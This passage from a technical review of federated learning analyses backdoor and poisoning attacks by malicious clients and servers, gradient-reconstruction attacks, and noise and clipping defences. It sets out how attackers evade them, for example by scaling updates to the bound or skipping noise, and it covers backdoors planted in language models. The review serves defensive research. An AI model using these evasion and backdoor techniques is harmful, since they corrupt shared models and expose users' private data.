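It also preserved more accuracy. The model remained about 90% accurate with clipping or weak DP but only 62% accurate with local noise. For central noise, Naseri and colleagues report 86% in one passage and 78% in another. The two values of $\varepsilon$ aren't comparable, because the local noise protects single records and the central noise protects whole clients.

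The formal guarantee doesn't explain why central noise worked so well. The $\varepsilon$ of 3 for the whole training run assumes random sampling, under which a client would join about four of the 300 rounds. A single attacker who joins all 300 has far more influence than such a client. If the attackers are different clients who make up a thirtieth of the population, there are 80 of them, and group privacy at $\varepsilon = 3$ gives no useful limit on the combined influence of even two.

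The defences were less effective against larger groups of attackers. In a second set-up, all 100 clients, with 2,400 pictures each, took part in every round. With 50 attackers, clipping at 5 reduced the success rate from 98% to 47%, and weak DP reduced it to 42%. Accuracy fell from 96% to 91% with clipping and to 84% with weak DP. With ten attackers, central noise at $\varepsilon = 3$ reduced the success rate from 67% to 20%, but accuracy fell from 98% to 82%.

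Local noise was also less effective on text. In a test with 51,548 Reddit users and $\varepsilon = 1.7$, it reduced the success rates of three backdoors from around 80% to between 43% and 55%. The word predictor's accuracy fell from 19% to 15%.

### When attackers leave out the local noise

In these tests of local noise, the attackers clipped and added noise as instructed. When Naseri and colleagues repeated the test with 100 clients but let the attackers skip both steps, the backdoor's success rate rose to almost 100% for any number of attackers from 10 to 90. With ten attackers, the rate had been 67% without any defence, so clipping and noise applied only by the honest clients made the backdoor more effective.

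With 30 attackers and no defence, the attack's success rate was already 97%. Local noise reduced it to 35% if the attackers added the noise too, but the rate was almost 100% if they didn't. The honest clients' noise still lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 76%.

Naseri and colleagues explain that clipping and noise restrict what honest clients can learn, while a client that skips these steps can have a larger effect on the average. The server in this test did not clip the updates it received. Clipping them would have limited how much longer the attackers' updates could be than the honest clients', but the honest clients' updates would still have been noisier.

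### Attackers who use the whole bound

*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested defences against a worst-case attacker who knows the server's method, its settings and every honest update before sending its own. The experiments used a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. One malicious client was enough to defeat clipping. Its attack succeeded 90.5% of the time, compared with 99.6% with no defence. The model classified 87.9% of ordinary pictures correctly, so its accuracy gave little sign of the attack.

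This attacker needed very little of what it knew to beat clipping. It trained a backdoored model and scaled the update to exactly the clipping bound, which any client can do if the server announces the bound. Fenaux and colleagues found that one attacker could beat any bound that still allowed the model to learn properly.

FLAME is a defence that groups updates by direction to find outliers, clips the rest to their median length and adds noise. In experiments, attacks on it by two malicious clients out of 20 succeeded 55.6% of the time, and attacks by eight succeeded 98.3% of the time. FLAME's noise is meant to stop small numbers of attackers, but attackers can combine several small updates that each look normal.

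Fenaux and colleagues argue that clipping and outlier detection stop updates that differ greatly from honest ones but let smaller changes through. Fine-tuning the model on clean data after each round removes weak backdoors but can't remove strong ones without damaging the model. One attacker beat fine-tuning alone 87.5% of the time. Three combinations of outlier detection and fine-tuning, one of which used FLAME, withstood every attack the researchers tried. But for these combinations, the server must hold some clean data, such as 2,000 pictures, and inspect individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents.

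One client in 20 is a large share of a round, equivalent to 50 of the 1,000 clients in the running example. The attacker in *DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had fewer opportunities. It controlled one client out of 100, and the server picked ten at random in each round, so over a 50-round attack it would take part five times on average. The attacker didn't know which defence the server used.

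This attacker designs a small patch that is easy for a model to learn, rather than using a fixed mark. It makes several copies of the shared model, trains them on different parts of its own data at different learning rates, and adjusts the patch until it fools all of them. It then trains on pictures with this patch. The copies represent different ways honest clients might change the model, so the patch should keep working as training continues.

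On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 100% of the time against clipping at 1.0, with or without noise, and 90.6% of the time against clipping at 0.1. Over the same short period, Neurotoxin, an older attack designed to make backdoors last, succeeded 63.5% of the time with ten malicious clients and no defence, but only 3.4% of the time against clipping at 1.0. The same defence can therefore appear strong or useless depending on the attack used to test it.

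Some of the attack's success on CIFAR-10 didn't come from poisoning. Qin and colleagues showed the patch to a model that had never received a malicious update, and it still caused the intended error 50.4% of the time. The patch partly exploits weaknesses that any model trained on this task may have. Tests on TinyImageNet, a harder set of pictures, give clearer evidence because the patch did not have this effect there. The attack succeeded 78% of the time without a defence, 90.5% against clipping and 91.3% against clipping with noise. Qin and colleagues used only one random seed, so chance may explain why the defended models did worse.

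### Rare inputs

A backdoor that links a rare input to a common ending needs a smaller update, so it fits more easily within a clipping bound. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured this by changing one word at a time in their restaurant sentence. The update for "is delicious" had a length of 53.3. Replacing "is" in the input with the much rarer "tastes" reduced the length to 26.7, while replacing the ending "delicious" with the rare word "palatable" increased it to 89.5.

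Attackers can also divide an update between them. At a clipping bound of 15, sending the original update in one round takes four attackers, while sending the version with "tastes" takes only two.

Backdoors with rare triggers also tend to last longer, because honest clients seldom have data that would correct them. In this word predictor, 94% of the weights belonged to the layer that represents individual words, and a client changed only the weights for words in its own text, so an attacker's changes to the weights for a rare word could last for many rounds. Tests like that of Sun and colleagues, where honest clients have correct examples of the targeted inputs, may therefore make clipping look more effective than it would be against rare triggers.

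### Results side by side

The table gives attack success rates without and with each defence. For untargeted attacks, it instead gives the share of the model's accuracy that the attack destroyed. Accuracy losses are in percentage points, except for those from Hong and colleagues, which are shares of the original accuracy. A dash marks a missing comparison.

| Study | Attack | Attackers | Defence | Success without | Success with | Accuracy lost to defence |
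|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | Word backdoor | 5% of one round | Clipping at 15, noise 0.1 | – | 25% | Large |
| Sun and colleagues | 7s read as 1s | 1 in 30, every round | Clipping at 3 | 89% | 5% | Almost none |
| Hong and colleagues | One poisoned record | 1 record in 10,000 | Clipping at 0.1 | 46.6% | 9.3% | Under 10% |
| | Several poisoned records | About 5 records | Clipping at 0.1 | 100% | At least 94.7% | 1% |
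| | Several poisoned records | About 28 records | Clipping at 4, $z = 0.4$ | 100% | 7.1% | 75% |
| | Untargeted, swapped labels | 40 per 100 clean pictures | Clipping at 4 | 2.8% | 1.1% | – |
| | Untargeted, optimised | 40 per 100 clean pictures | Clipping at 2 | 17.8% | 21.7% | – |
| Naseri and colleagues | White pixel | 1 in 30, every round | Clipping at 5 | 88% | 37% | About 2 |
| | | | Clipping at 3 | 88% | 7% | About 2 |
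| | | | Weak DP | 88% | 16% | About 2 |
| | | | Local noise, $\varepsilon = 3$ | 88% | 10% | 30 |
| | | | Central noise, $\varepsilon = 3$ | 88% | 6% | 6 to 14 |
| | White pixel | 30 in 100 | Local noise by all clients | 97% | 35% | 26 |
| | | | Local noise by honest clients only | 97% | Almost 100% | 20 |
| Fenaux and colleagues | Scaled to the bound | 1 in 20 | Clipping | 99.6% | 90.5% | None |
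| | Adapted to FLAME | 2 in 20 | FLAME | – | 55.6% | – |
| Qin and colleagues | Optimised patch, CIFAR-10 | 1 in 100 | Clipping at 0.1 | 100% | 90.6% | – |
| | | | Clipping at 1.0, weak noise | 100% | 100% | – |
| | Optimised patch, TinyImageNet | 1 in 100 | Clipping | 78% | 90.5% | – |
| | | | Clipping, weak noise | 78% | 91.3% | – |

Neither of the 2025 studies tested clipping with enough noise for a useful $\varepsilon$. Qin and colleagues used noise with a standard deviation of only 0.0015. With ten clients a round and a clipping bound of 1, an attacker who takes part five times can move the model by up to 0.5 in one direction. Over 50 rounds, the noise adds up to about 0.01 in that direction, even if the server adds all of it to the average.

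With $z = 1$, the noise along the attacker's direction would add up to about 0.7, more than the attacker's total push. But a standard ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, so the full noise vector in each round would have a length of about 330, while the average of ten clipped updates has a length of at most 1. The model would learn almost nothing unless the server averaged updates from far more clients in each round.

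## Whether one noise level can serve both purposes

Both threats vary in strength during training, and constant noise doesn't adjust for this. Wei and colleagues, who studied the two threats together in 2025, found that updates reveal the most about private data early in training, while poisoning does the most damage late. They proposed noise that decreases as training goes on.

### When each threat is greatest

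Updates reveal the most about the training data at the start of training, before the gradients shrink. Wei and colleagues found in their tests that reconstructions got worse after just a few local steps. Constant noise also hides a small gradient more thoroughly than a large one, so noise large enough for the first rounds is larger than necessary in the last ones.

That excess is costly. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, apply a standard result about gradient descent to show why. On a strongly convex (steadily curved) loss, training with constant noise never settles at the minimum. The expected loss levels off at up to

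$$\frac{\eta\, l\, M}{2c}$$

above it, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $M$ is the variance of the noise summed over all weights, and $c$ and $l$ are the smallest and largest curvature of the loss. Reducing either the noise or the learning rate lowers this floor.

Poisoning follows the opposite pattern, doing more damage late in training than early. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, 2020) trained image classifiers for 200 rounds with 50 clients, five of which the server picked each round. A tenth of the clients mislabelled the pictures of one class. When these clients took part only in the first 75 rounds, the model soon recovered and ended up about as good as an unpoisoned one. When they took part only after round 75, the result depended on the last few rounds. If at least one malicious client joined the final round, the share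 of the victim class's pictures that the model recognised was 12 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10, and 24 points lower on a set of clothing pictures, than if none did.

Backdoors also last longer when attackers plant them late. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' next-word predictor, backdoors planted in very early rounds disappeared quickly, while those planted in the last tenth of training lasted a long time. They explain that early training teaches patterns common to all clients, while later updates reflect peculiarities of each client's data. But an attacker can start too late. In the CIFAR-10 tests in *Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (2025), the model converged around round 200. Poisoning worked best when it began between rounds 100 and 200, and less well when it began much later, probably because the model had too little time to learn the backdoor.

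Wei and colleagues got similar results when they poisoned either the first 120 or the last 60 of 200 rounds. They cite catastrophic forgetting as a reason, meaning the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned earlier when they train on something else. They also found that poisoned gradients stayed large while those from honest clients shrank, so the poisoned share of the average grew. However, their attackers were unusually active, since each update the server received had a 60% to 90% chance of coming from a malicious client.

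### Noise that shrinks during training

The changing noise comes from earlier work by the same group. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Securing Distributed SGD against Gradient Leakage Threats*, have each client add noise during its local training, so that even someone who spies on the client's device sees only noisy gradients. At each local step, the client does the following:

1. Compute a gradient for every example in the batch and clip it to length $C$, layer by layer.
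2. Find the length $S$ of the longest clipped gradient.
3. Average the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $z_t S$ to every weight.
4. Take a training step with the result.

In step 3, DP-SGD would use $C$, the largest length any gradient could have. This method instead uses $S$, the largest gradient length in the current batch, so the noise shrinks with the gradients. The multiplier $z_t$ also falls from round to round. It can fall linearly, as $z_0(1-\gamma t)$, exponentially, as $z_0e^{-\gamma t}$, or in steps, or it can fall and restart in cycles.

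The 2025 tests against reconstruction compared this changing noise with fixed noise at $C = 4$ and $z = 6$, which has a standard deviation of 24. The changing noise started at about the same level, and its multiplier fell exponentially to 3. For example, if the longest gradient has length 2 at first, the multiplier starts at 12. If that length has fallen to 0.5 by the end, the final standard deviation is $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$, a sixteenth of the original. The multiplier can't fall much further without weakening privacy. Ignoring sampling, the average privacy loss of a step is proportional to $1/z^2$, so it is already 16 times as large at $z = 3$ as at $z = 12$.

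Reconstruction error in the table is the mean squared error per pixel, and Wei and colleagues count an attack as failed if the error exceeds 0.4.

| Pictures | Measure | No noise | Fixed noise | Changing noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Accuracy | 98.0% | 95.6% | 97.7% |
| | Reconstruction error | 0.014 | 4.95 | 5.03 |
| Clothing | Accuracy | 86.1% | 82.6% | 85.4% |
| | Reconstruction error | 0.014 | 4.92 | 5.06 |
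| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 67.4% | 63.3% | 64.2% |
| | Reconstruction error | 0.12 | 2.77 | 2.89 |
| Faces | Accuracy | 69.5% | 64.9% | 68.3% |
| | Reconstruction error | 0.17 | 2.79 | 2.86 |

Both kinds of noise stopped the attack. The changing noise recovered most of the lost accuracy on digits, clothing and faces, but less than a quarter of it on CIFAR-10. Its slightly higher reconstruction errors don't show that it protects better. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an error above 1 only means that the attacker's search left the range of valid pixel values. The attack was also a form of distance matching, which works poorly with noise.

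The gain in accuracy came from using $S$ instead of $C$. In their 2023 tests, Wei and colleagues kept the multiplier at 6 and changed only the sensitivity. Accuracy was 97.9% on digits, 64.5% on CIFAR-10 and 68.3% on faces, which was as good as or slightly better than with a falling multiplier.

Using $S$ also undermines the formal guarantee, because the size of the noise reveals information about the data, as it does with a clipping bound set to the median gradient length. If every gradient in a batch has length 0.5, adding an example whose gradient has length 2 quadruples the noise. In a model with a million weights, an observer of that step can estimate the size of the noise to within about 0.1%, and so can tell whether the example was included. Wei and colleagues calculate the same $\varepsilon$ of 0.82 for the digits with either sensitivity, but their proof uses the same $S$ for both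 datasets and assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have. The reconstruction experiments don't depend on this proof.

### Changing noise against poisoning

In the 2025 poisoning tests, malicious clients tried to make the model label one class of pictures as another. The table shows the model's F1 score on the victim class, which accounts for both missed pictures and false alarms. To remove outliers, the server reduces the updates to their main directions of variation and discards any updates that form a separate cluster.

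| False label | Malicious clients | No noise | Changing noise | Changing noise and outlier removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Truck" (CIFAR-10) | None | 88.1% | 85.9% | 87.4% |
| | 5% | 75.6% | 82.5% | 87.3% |
| | 10% | 50.3% | 78.7% | 87.1% |
| "Cat" (CIFAR-10) | None | 78.4% | 74.8% | 77.1% |
| | 5% | 66.5% | 72.1% | 76.0% |
| | 10% | 40.3% | 69.6% | 73.9% |
| "Shirt" (clothing) | None | 92.5% | 90.5% | 91.4% |
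| | 5% | 76.0% | 86.7% | 88.2% |
| | 10% | 51.6% | 82.5% | 86.9% |
| "Tiger Woods" (faces) | None | 70.6% | 67.9% | 68.6% |
| | 5% | 62.3% | 65.1% | 68.4% |
| | 10% | 51.1% | 60.9% | 67.7% |

With 10% malicious clients, changing noise undid about three quarters of the damage in the "truck" test and half of it in the "Tiger Woods" test. It also made the model worse at other classes. In the "truck" test, its score on them fell from 72.6% to 68.0% even without an attack.

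Wei and colleagues describe changing noise as much more effective against poisoning than constant noise, but they report no scores in this test for constant noise, clipping alone or outlier removal alone. Outlier removal may have done as well without any noise. Their attackers changed only their training data and followed the rest of the procedure, including adding the noise. Naseri and colleagues found that local noise can strengthen a backdoor if attackers don't add it themselves.

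The noise also started at a lower standard deviation in the poisoning test (5) than in the reconstruction test (about 24). Wei and colleagues state that a standard deviation of 5 was enough to stop reconstruction in the early rounds, but the errors in the first table were measured with the stronger noise.

### The conflict over timing

Noise that shrinks during training is weakest when poisoning is most effective. In the example with $C = 4$, the standard deviation of the noise falls from 24 to 1.5, but the clipping bound doesn't change. A poisoned gradient of length 4 is at first a sixth as long as the typical noise in its direction, and by the end it is 2.7 times as long. A client that trains on poisoned data as instructed adds somewhat more noise than this, because its long gradients increase $S$, but a client that writes its own update can leave out the extra noise.

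Wei and colleagues acknowledge that late noise may be too small to cancel poisoning, so they added outlier removal. But noise can interfere with outlier removal. In their plots, poisoned updates stood apart from honest ones under noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 and mixed with them under noise with a standard deviation of 1. They take the mixing as a sign that noise cancels the poisoning, but it also means that a server can no longer pick out the poisoned updates. Secure aggregation would interfere too, by hiding the individual updates that outlier removal needs.

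They also acknowledge that the right amount of noise for each round is still an open question and that the method works only if few clients are malicious. They argue that DP noise keeps the average close to the direction of the majority, so it can't help once most updates for a class are poisoned. This overstates the protection even against small groups of attackers, because noise obscures their effect on the average without moving the average towards the honest updates.

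The conflict might ease if the server lowered the clipping bound as honest gradients shrank. An attacker's largest possible push would then shrink along with the noise. The ratio of push to noise would depend only on the multiplier, so a constant multiplier would give the same protection against a single push in every round. Wei and colleagues didn't test this against poisoning, but in 2023 they tested two existing methods that adapt the clipping bound and found that neither stopped reconstruction. Reconstruction succeeded within nine search steps on digits and 28 on faces, probably because the early rounds had too little noise. A falling bound would therefore also need a large multiplier from the start.

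For very large models, there may be no useful noise level. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes an attack in which a malicious server reconstructs clients' text from their updates and uses it to plant a backdoor in a language model. The largest noise multiplier at which training remained stable was 0.0001, with a clipping bound of 5. This noise made the reconstructions less accurate, but it didn't remove the backdoor and clearly reduced the model's performance. If clients train all of the roughly eight billion weights in the attacked models, even this multiplier produces a noise vector of length 45, nine times the clipping bound.

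### Noise designed only against reconstruction

Some newer methods choose the direction of the noise, or the weights that receive it, to preserve accuracy. Ren and Zhang's method, NODE (near-orthogonal gradient projection), adds noise only at right angles to the gradient. The client draws a random vector, removes the part that lies along its gradient $g$, scales the rest to length $\|g\|\tan\theta$ and adds it to $g$. The result makes an angle $\theta$ with $g$. When $\cos\theta$ is 0.2, the noise is 4.9 times as long as the gradient, and when it is 0.1, about ten times. Since the noise shrinks with the gradient, the floor on the loss disappears.

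Ren and Zhang tested NODE on CIFAR-10 with three clients and five reconstruction attacks. CI-Net, the strongest attack against an undefended model, uses a generative network. The similarity score has a maximum of 1, which means the pictures are identical.

| Defence | Accuracy | Average similarity, five attacks | Similarity, CI-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary Gaussian noise, 0.004 | 85.1% | 0.17 | 0.29 |
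| NODE, cosine 0.2 | 90.3% | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| NODE, cosine 0.1 | 89.3% | 0.06 | 0.08 |

These results are better than those of ordinary noise on both counts, but they demonstrate privacy only against these attacks. Ren and Zhang claim that NODE has the same DP guarantee as ordinary noise of a similar size. It can't, because an observer with two candidate gradients can identify the true one by computing each candidate's cosine with the noisy gradient, which is exactly 0.2 for the true gradient and almost certainly not for the other.

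The noise is also spread across all of the roughly 11 million directions in ResNet-18, the network used in the experiments, and at most 3,072 of those matter for reconstructing one CIFAR-10 picture. At a cosine of 0.2, the noise in the directions that matter is only about 8% as long as the gradient, or about 33% for a batch of 16 pictures. An attack designed for NODE might therefore recover much more than the five existing attacks did.

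*TIP* (Wang and Su, 2026), short for targeted interpretable perturbation, adds noise only to selected weights. After ordinary local training, the client scores the channels of each convolutional layer by how much they contribute to recognising one sample picture per class, then adds noise to the filters of the top 10%. The noise is meant to affect only high frequencies, which carry fine detail, and not the low frequencies that matter more for classification.

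With a generator-based attack on CIFAR-10, the PSNR of the recovered pictures fell from 20.4 without noise to 11.2 with TIP and 10.3 with ordinary noise on all the weights. The network also learned faster with TIP than with ordinary noise in a test on CIFAR-10. However, the reconstruction scores are averages over only ten pictures per dataset, and an attacker who knows the method could try matching just the 90% of channels without noise. It is also doubtful that frequency explains the result. Wang and Su's formula spares frequencies within 0.5 of the centre of a filter's frequency grid, but the filters in their network have odd widths, so the nearest grid point is 0.71 from the centre and the formula, taken literally, spares no frequencies.

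### Whether direction-preserving noise can blunt poisoning

Neither paper tests malicious clients, but NODE is designed to preserve the direction of any gradient it receives. If a client trains on poisoned data and then applies NODE, the noise should average out and the poisoned direction should remain.

NODE also obscures an attacker's push on the average much less than DP noise does. In the running example, if all 1,000 clients send gradients of length 1 with NODE at a cosine of 0.2, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of about 0.00016 along a typical direction. One attacker moves the average by 0.001, more than six times as much. With central noise at $z = 1$, the standard deviation equals the attacker's push. NODE doesn't limit the length of an update either, so an attacker can still scale up its own.

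Clipping updates on the server would limit their length but give attackers a new advantage. At a cosine of 0.2, a noisy update is five times as long as the gradient inside it. If the server clips this update to length $C$, only $0.2C$ of it points in the gradient's direction, and the rest is noise. An attacker who leaves out the noise can use the full length $C$. Attackers who make up a sixth of the clients could push as hard as all the honest clients together, even if the honest clients' gradients all pointed the same way. At a cosine of 0.1, one eleventh would be enough.

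TIP has a similar weakness. It is designed to preserve the features the model needs to classify pictures, and for a client with poisoned data those include the features of the backdoor. Noise on a tenth of the channels might disturb a backdoor that relies on them, but the method isn't designed to do so, and a malicious client can skip adding the noise. To weaken poisoning while preserving the directions of honest gradients, a defence needs some way to tell poisoned gradients from honest ones, such as outlier removal.

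Noise in every direction, at a level that stays high relative to the clipping bound until training ends, would suit both threats. It would also cost the most accuracy, and it leaves the disagreement over who adds the noise:

| | Against reconstruction | Against poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Strongest in early rounds, when gradients are longest | Strong until training ends, especially near convergence |
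| Size | Large compared with one client's update | Large compared with the attackers' combined push on the average, after clipping |
| Direction | All directions for a DP guarantee; right angles to the gradient can stop existing attacks | All directions, because the server doesn't know which one the attackers will choose |
| Place | On the update before the server can read it | On the combined update, after the server has clipped each client's contribution |
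| Who must apply it | Each honest client, or enough honest clients together if secure aggregation hides their updates | The server, or clients whose clipping and noise someone can check |

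## When noise helps the attacker

Noise that clients add before sending their updates can help an attacker in three ways. The server must accept updates with very large norms, poisoned updates are harder to tell from honest ones, and many robust aggregation rules lose their guarantees.

### Room for oversized updates

In the running example, local noise lengthens an honest update from at most 1 to about 1,000. The server can reject updates much longer than 1,000, but it has to accept updates of about that length, even one that contains no noise and points entirely in the attacker's chosen direction.

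Such an update moves the average by 1,000/1,000 = 1. To move it as far, all 1,000 honest clients would have to push in exactly the same direction. The local noise in the average has a standard deviation of only 0.032 along any one direction, so the attacker's push is about 32 times as large. In general,

$$\frac{\text{push}}{\text{noise}} = \frac{\sqrt{d}\,zC/n}{zC/\sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

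When the noise is much longer than the clipped update, the noise multiplier and the clipping bound cancel out of the ratio. Adding more noise then doesn't help, because it also lets the attacker send a longer update. The ratio rises with model size and falls with the number of clients.

| | Attacker's push on the average | Noise in that direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central noise, after the server clips | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |
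| Local noise, attacker adds it too | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.03 |
| Local noise, attacker sends length 1,000 without noise | 1 | 0.032 | 32 |
| Distributed noise, attacker sends length 32 without noise | 0.032 | 0.001 | 32 |

The last row assumes someone checks the length of each update only after the client adds its share of the noise. Central noise from a trusted server avoids the problem because the server clips the updates before adding noise.

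Clipping the noisy updates again doesn't help. If the server shrinks every update to length 1, an honest client's update has a length of only about 0.001 in the direction it had before noise was added, while the attacker's update keeps its full length in the chosen direction. Comparing updates works better against several attackers who send the same vector, because honest noisy updates are nearly at right angles to one another. It doesn't expose a single attacker, whose update matches no other. That attacker can also mix in some noise. An update with length 700 in the chosen direction and 714 of noise has the usual total length and still moves the average by 0.7.

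*Towards the Robustness of Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Qi, Wang and Huang, 2024) tested this kind of attack with 100 clients, 15% of them malicious. The table shows how often the backdoor succeeded, with the model's ordinary accuracy in brackets.

| Pictures | No noise | All clients add noise | Attackers leave out the noise | Attackers also match the noisy length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
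| Handwritten digits | 99.8% (98.9%) | 14.5% (97.8%) | 17.1% (97.9%) | 99.8% (91.5%) |
| Handwritten characters | 100% (84.5%) | 3.1% (78.1%) | 2.4% (78.3%) | 98.2% (50.0%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.4% (68.4%) | 16.8% (45.1%) | 53.6% (47.5%) | 100% (10.0%) |

Leaving out the attacker's noise made little difference on digits and characters, because honest clients still supplied about 92% of the total noise's standard deviation. Scaling up the poisoned updates by a factor of about 100 restored the backdoor. The evidence is clearest on digits, where the model stayed fairly accurate. On CIFAR-10, the 10% accuracy means that the model gave the same answer for every picture, so the attack destroyed the model rather than planting a backdoor. Naseri and colleagues also saw a backdoor grow stronger when only honest clients added noise.

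### Why local privacy amplifies manipulation

The problem extends beyond gradients. Cheu, Smith and Ullman explain in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (2019) that local DP makes each message almost independent of the sender's data. The server has to magnify small differences between messages to recover the weak signal, and this magnifies false messages along with honest ones.

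For example, suppose each of 1,000 users holds either +1 or −1 and reports the true value with probability 55% and the opposite value otherwise. The average report is a tenth of the true average, on average, so the server multiplies it by 10 to estimate the true average. If ten users who hold −1 pretend to hold +1 but randomise their reports as instructed, they raise the estimate by 0.02 on average. If they skip the randomisation and always report +1, they raise it by 0.11 on average.

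Cheu and colleagues proved that any locally private method in which each user sends a single message gives attackers extra influence. When $\varepsilon$ is small, $k$ of $n$ users can shift an estimated average by about $k/(\varepsilon n)$ by manipulating their messages, which is $1/\varepsilon$ times the effect of lying about their data. The factor rises to about $\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon$ when the server estimates how often people use each of $d$ words, so with 10,000 words and $\varepsilon = 1$, roughly 1% of users could make the result useless.

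For gradients, however, a different local method removes the attacker's $\sqrt{d}$ advantage:

1. The server publicly assigns each client a random direction.
2. The client reports only whether its gradient points along this direction or against it, and randomly flips some of its answers.
3. The server multiplies each direction by the client's answer and a factor of about $\sqrt{d}/\varepsilon$, then averages the results.

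A malicious client can choose only the sign of its vector. In the running example with $\varepsilon = 1$, that vector is still about 1,000 long, but only about 1 of that lies along the direction the attacker wants, so the client moves the average by about 0.001 in that direction instead of 1. The large ratio comes from letting clients generate their own noise, which allows an attacker to choose any direction.

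This method doesn't improve accuracy when everyone is honest. The error is still about $\sqrt{d/n}/\varepsilon$, or 32 in the example. The analysis covers one round of reports with $\varepsilon$ below 1. Cheu and colleagues recommend ensuring that users randomise correctly, or using cryptography to imitate central noise without a trusted server.

Companies have used local DP to collect statistics on browser homepages and popular emojis. Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols*, studied an attacker who registers fake users to make chosen items look popular. In two of the three methods they analysed, if 5% of users are fake, an item with a true frequency of 1% can appear to have a frequency of 17% at $\varepsilon = 1$ and an impossible 106% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. If the fake users lie about their item but follow the randomisation, the estimate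 is only about 6% at either value of $\varepsilon$.

In experiments on three datasets, an attack with 5% fake users pushed ten randomly chosen items into the top 15. The server could defend against the attack by forcing the estimated frequencies to add up to 1 and by removing users whose reports followed suspicious patterns. With ten target items, removing suspicious users almost eliminated the attack on one method, but the attack on another still raised the items' combined frequency by 43 percentage points with both defences in place.

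Stronger privacy doesn't help every attack. *Fine-grained Poisoning Attack to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (2022) describes attacks on mean and variance estimates that work better when privacy is weaker (large $\varepsilon$). Weakening the privacy guarantee is therefore not a reliable defence.

### Poisoned updates hidden by noise

An attacker who adds the noise as instructed has a weaker effect on the model but is harder to detect. In the running example, two honest noisy updates are about 1,414 apart, and this distance varies by about 1 by chance. If one of the updates is poisoned, the two are at most 2 apart before noise is added, which adds only about 0.001 to the typical distance between the noisy updates.

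A better test can't fully solve this, because the DP guarantee limits what the server can infer, whether it is looking for poison or private data. Suppose the server knows that a client's update, before noise was added, was one of two candidates, one honest and one poisoned. After one round with $z = 1$, it can pick the right one at most 84% of the time. In practice, the server doesn't know either candidate in advance, which makes the task harder.

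Leaving out the noise makes an update unusual, but it also makes some detectors more likely to keep it. Krum, for example, discards the updates farthest from the others. A short update without noise is about 1,000 away from each honest update, while the honest updates are 1,414 away from one another, so Krum tends to keep the attacker's update and discard honest ones.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, compared the two choices on handwritten digits. They had 120 clients, of whom 30 took part in each round, and 20% of the participants were malicious. Honest clients used DP-SGD with a record-level $\varepsilon$ of 1. Half of each malicious client's pictures contained a white square meant to trigger the backdoor. Li and colleagues tested six detectors and measured the share of honest updates and the share of malicious updates that each one kept.

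When the attackers left out the noise and no detector was used, the backdoor succeeded almost every time. DeepSight and FLAME removed most of these malicious updates, while FLShield removed honest and malicious updates alike. Krum and FreqFed mostly kept the malicious updates and discarded honest ones. When the attackers added noise, the backdoor was much weaker, but the detectors treated their updates almost the same as honest ones. Using a detector then barely reduced the backdoor's success, and several detectors made the model less accurate.

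A further test on digits, with two malicious clients among the 30 in a round, gives a less clear picture:

| Detector | Success, noise added | Malicious kept | Honest kept | Success, noise left out | Malicious kept | Honest kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | – | – | 89% | – | – |
| DeepSight | 30% | 100% | 100% | 68% | 73% | 98% |
| Krum | 20% | 41% | 82% | 95% | 99% | 78% |
| FLAME | 14% | 18% | 57% | 11% | 2% | 57% |
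| MESAS | 13% | 47% | 88% | 15% | 6% | 98% |
| FreqFed | 11% | 6% | 58% | 99.6% | 97% | 50% |
| FLShield | 19% | 34% | 41% | 23% | 45% | 43% |

Noise didn't completely hide the malicious updates here, and the FreqFed detector removed most of them. One likely reason is that record-level noise hides the effect of a single picture, whereas half of a malicious client's pictures were poisoned. With six attackers who added noise, the backdoor succeeded 97% of the time without a detector, 12% with FreqFed, and at least 69% with each of the other five detectors. But FreqFed failed when the attackers left out the noise, so a server that relied on it would have to know whether they had added any.

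Malicious clients can coordinate their updates so that noise hides their attack without weakening it. In Li and colleagues' main tests, these coordinated attacks succeeded 90.3% of the time on average against the six detectors. Every countermeasure Li and colleagues tried reduced accuracy or privacy.

Qi and colleagues found similar problems when they tested five existing defences against their lengthened updates. On handwritten characters, taking the median of each weight's updates left the backdoor's success rate at 61.6% and reduced the model's accuracy to 29.1%. Clipping left the success rate at 90.7%. Krum reduced accuracy to 5%, partly because it keeps only one update and so averages out none of the noise.

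Their own defence, Robust-DPFL, uses the fact that independent noise averages out across the weights. For an update $u$ with $d$ entries, the server computes

$$\text{score}(u) = \left|\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} u_j\right|$$

It then splits the clients into two groups by score and discards the higher-scoring group. In the running example, the noise in an honest update gives a score of about 0.001. A noiseless update of length 1,000 scores ten times as much if the cosine between it and a vector of equal entries is just 0.01.

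| Pictures | Success without defence | Success with Robust-DPFL | Accuracy with Robust-DPFL | Accuracy if the server knew whom to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.8% | 0.4% | 97.4% | 98.4% |
| Handwritten characters | 98.2% | 2.5% | 76.8% | 78.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 1.6% | 33.5% | 36.5% |

The defence works very well against this attack, but an attacker who knows the formula could subtract the average entry from every entry of its update. This would make the score zero and remove only one of the update's million independent directions. The main experiments don't include such an attacker. The method also discards one of the two groups every time, so it loses some honest updates when nobody is attacking.

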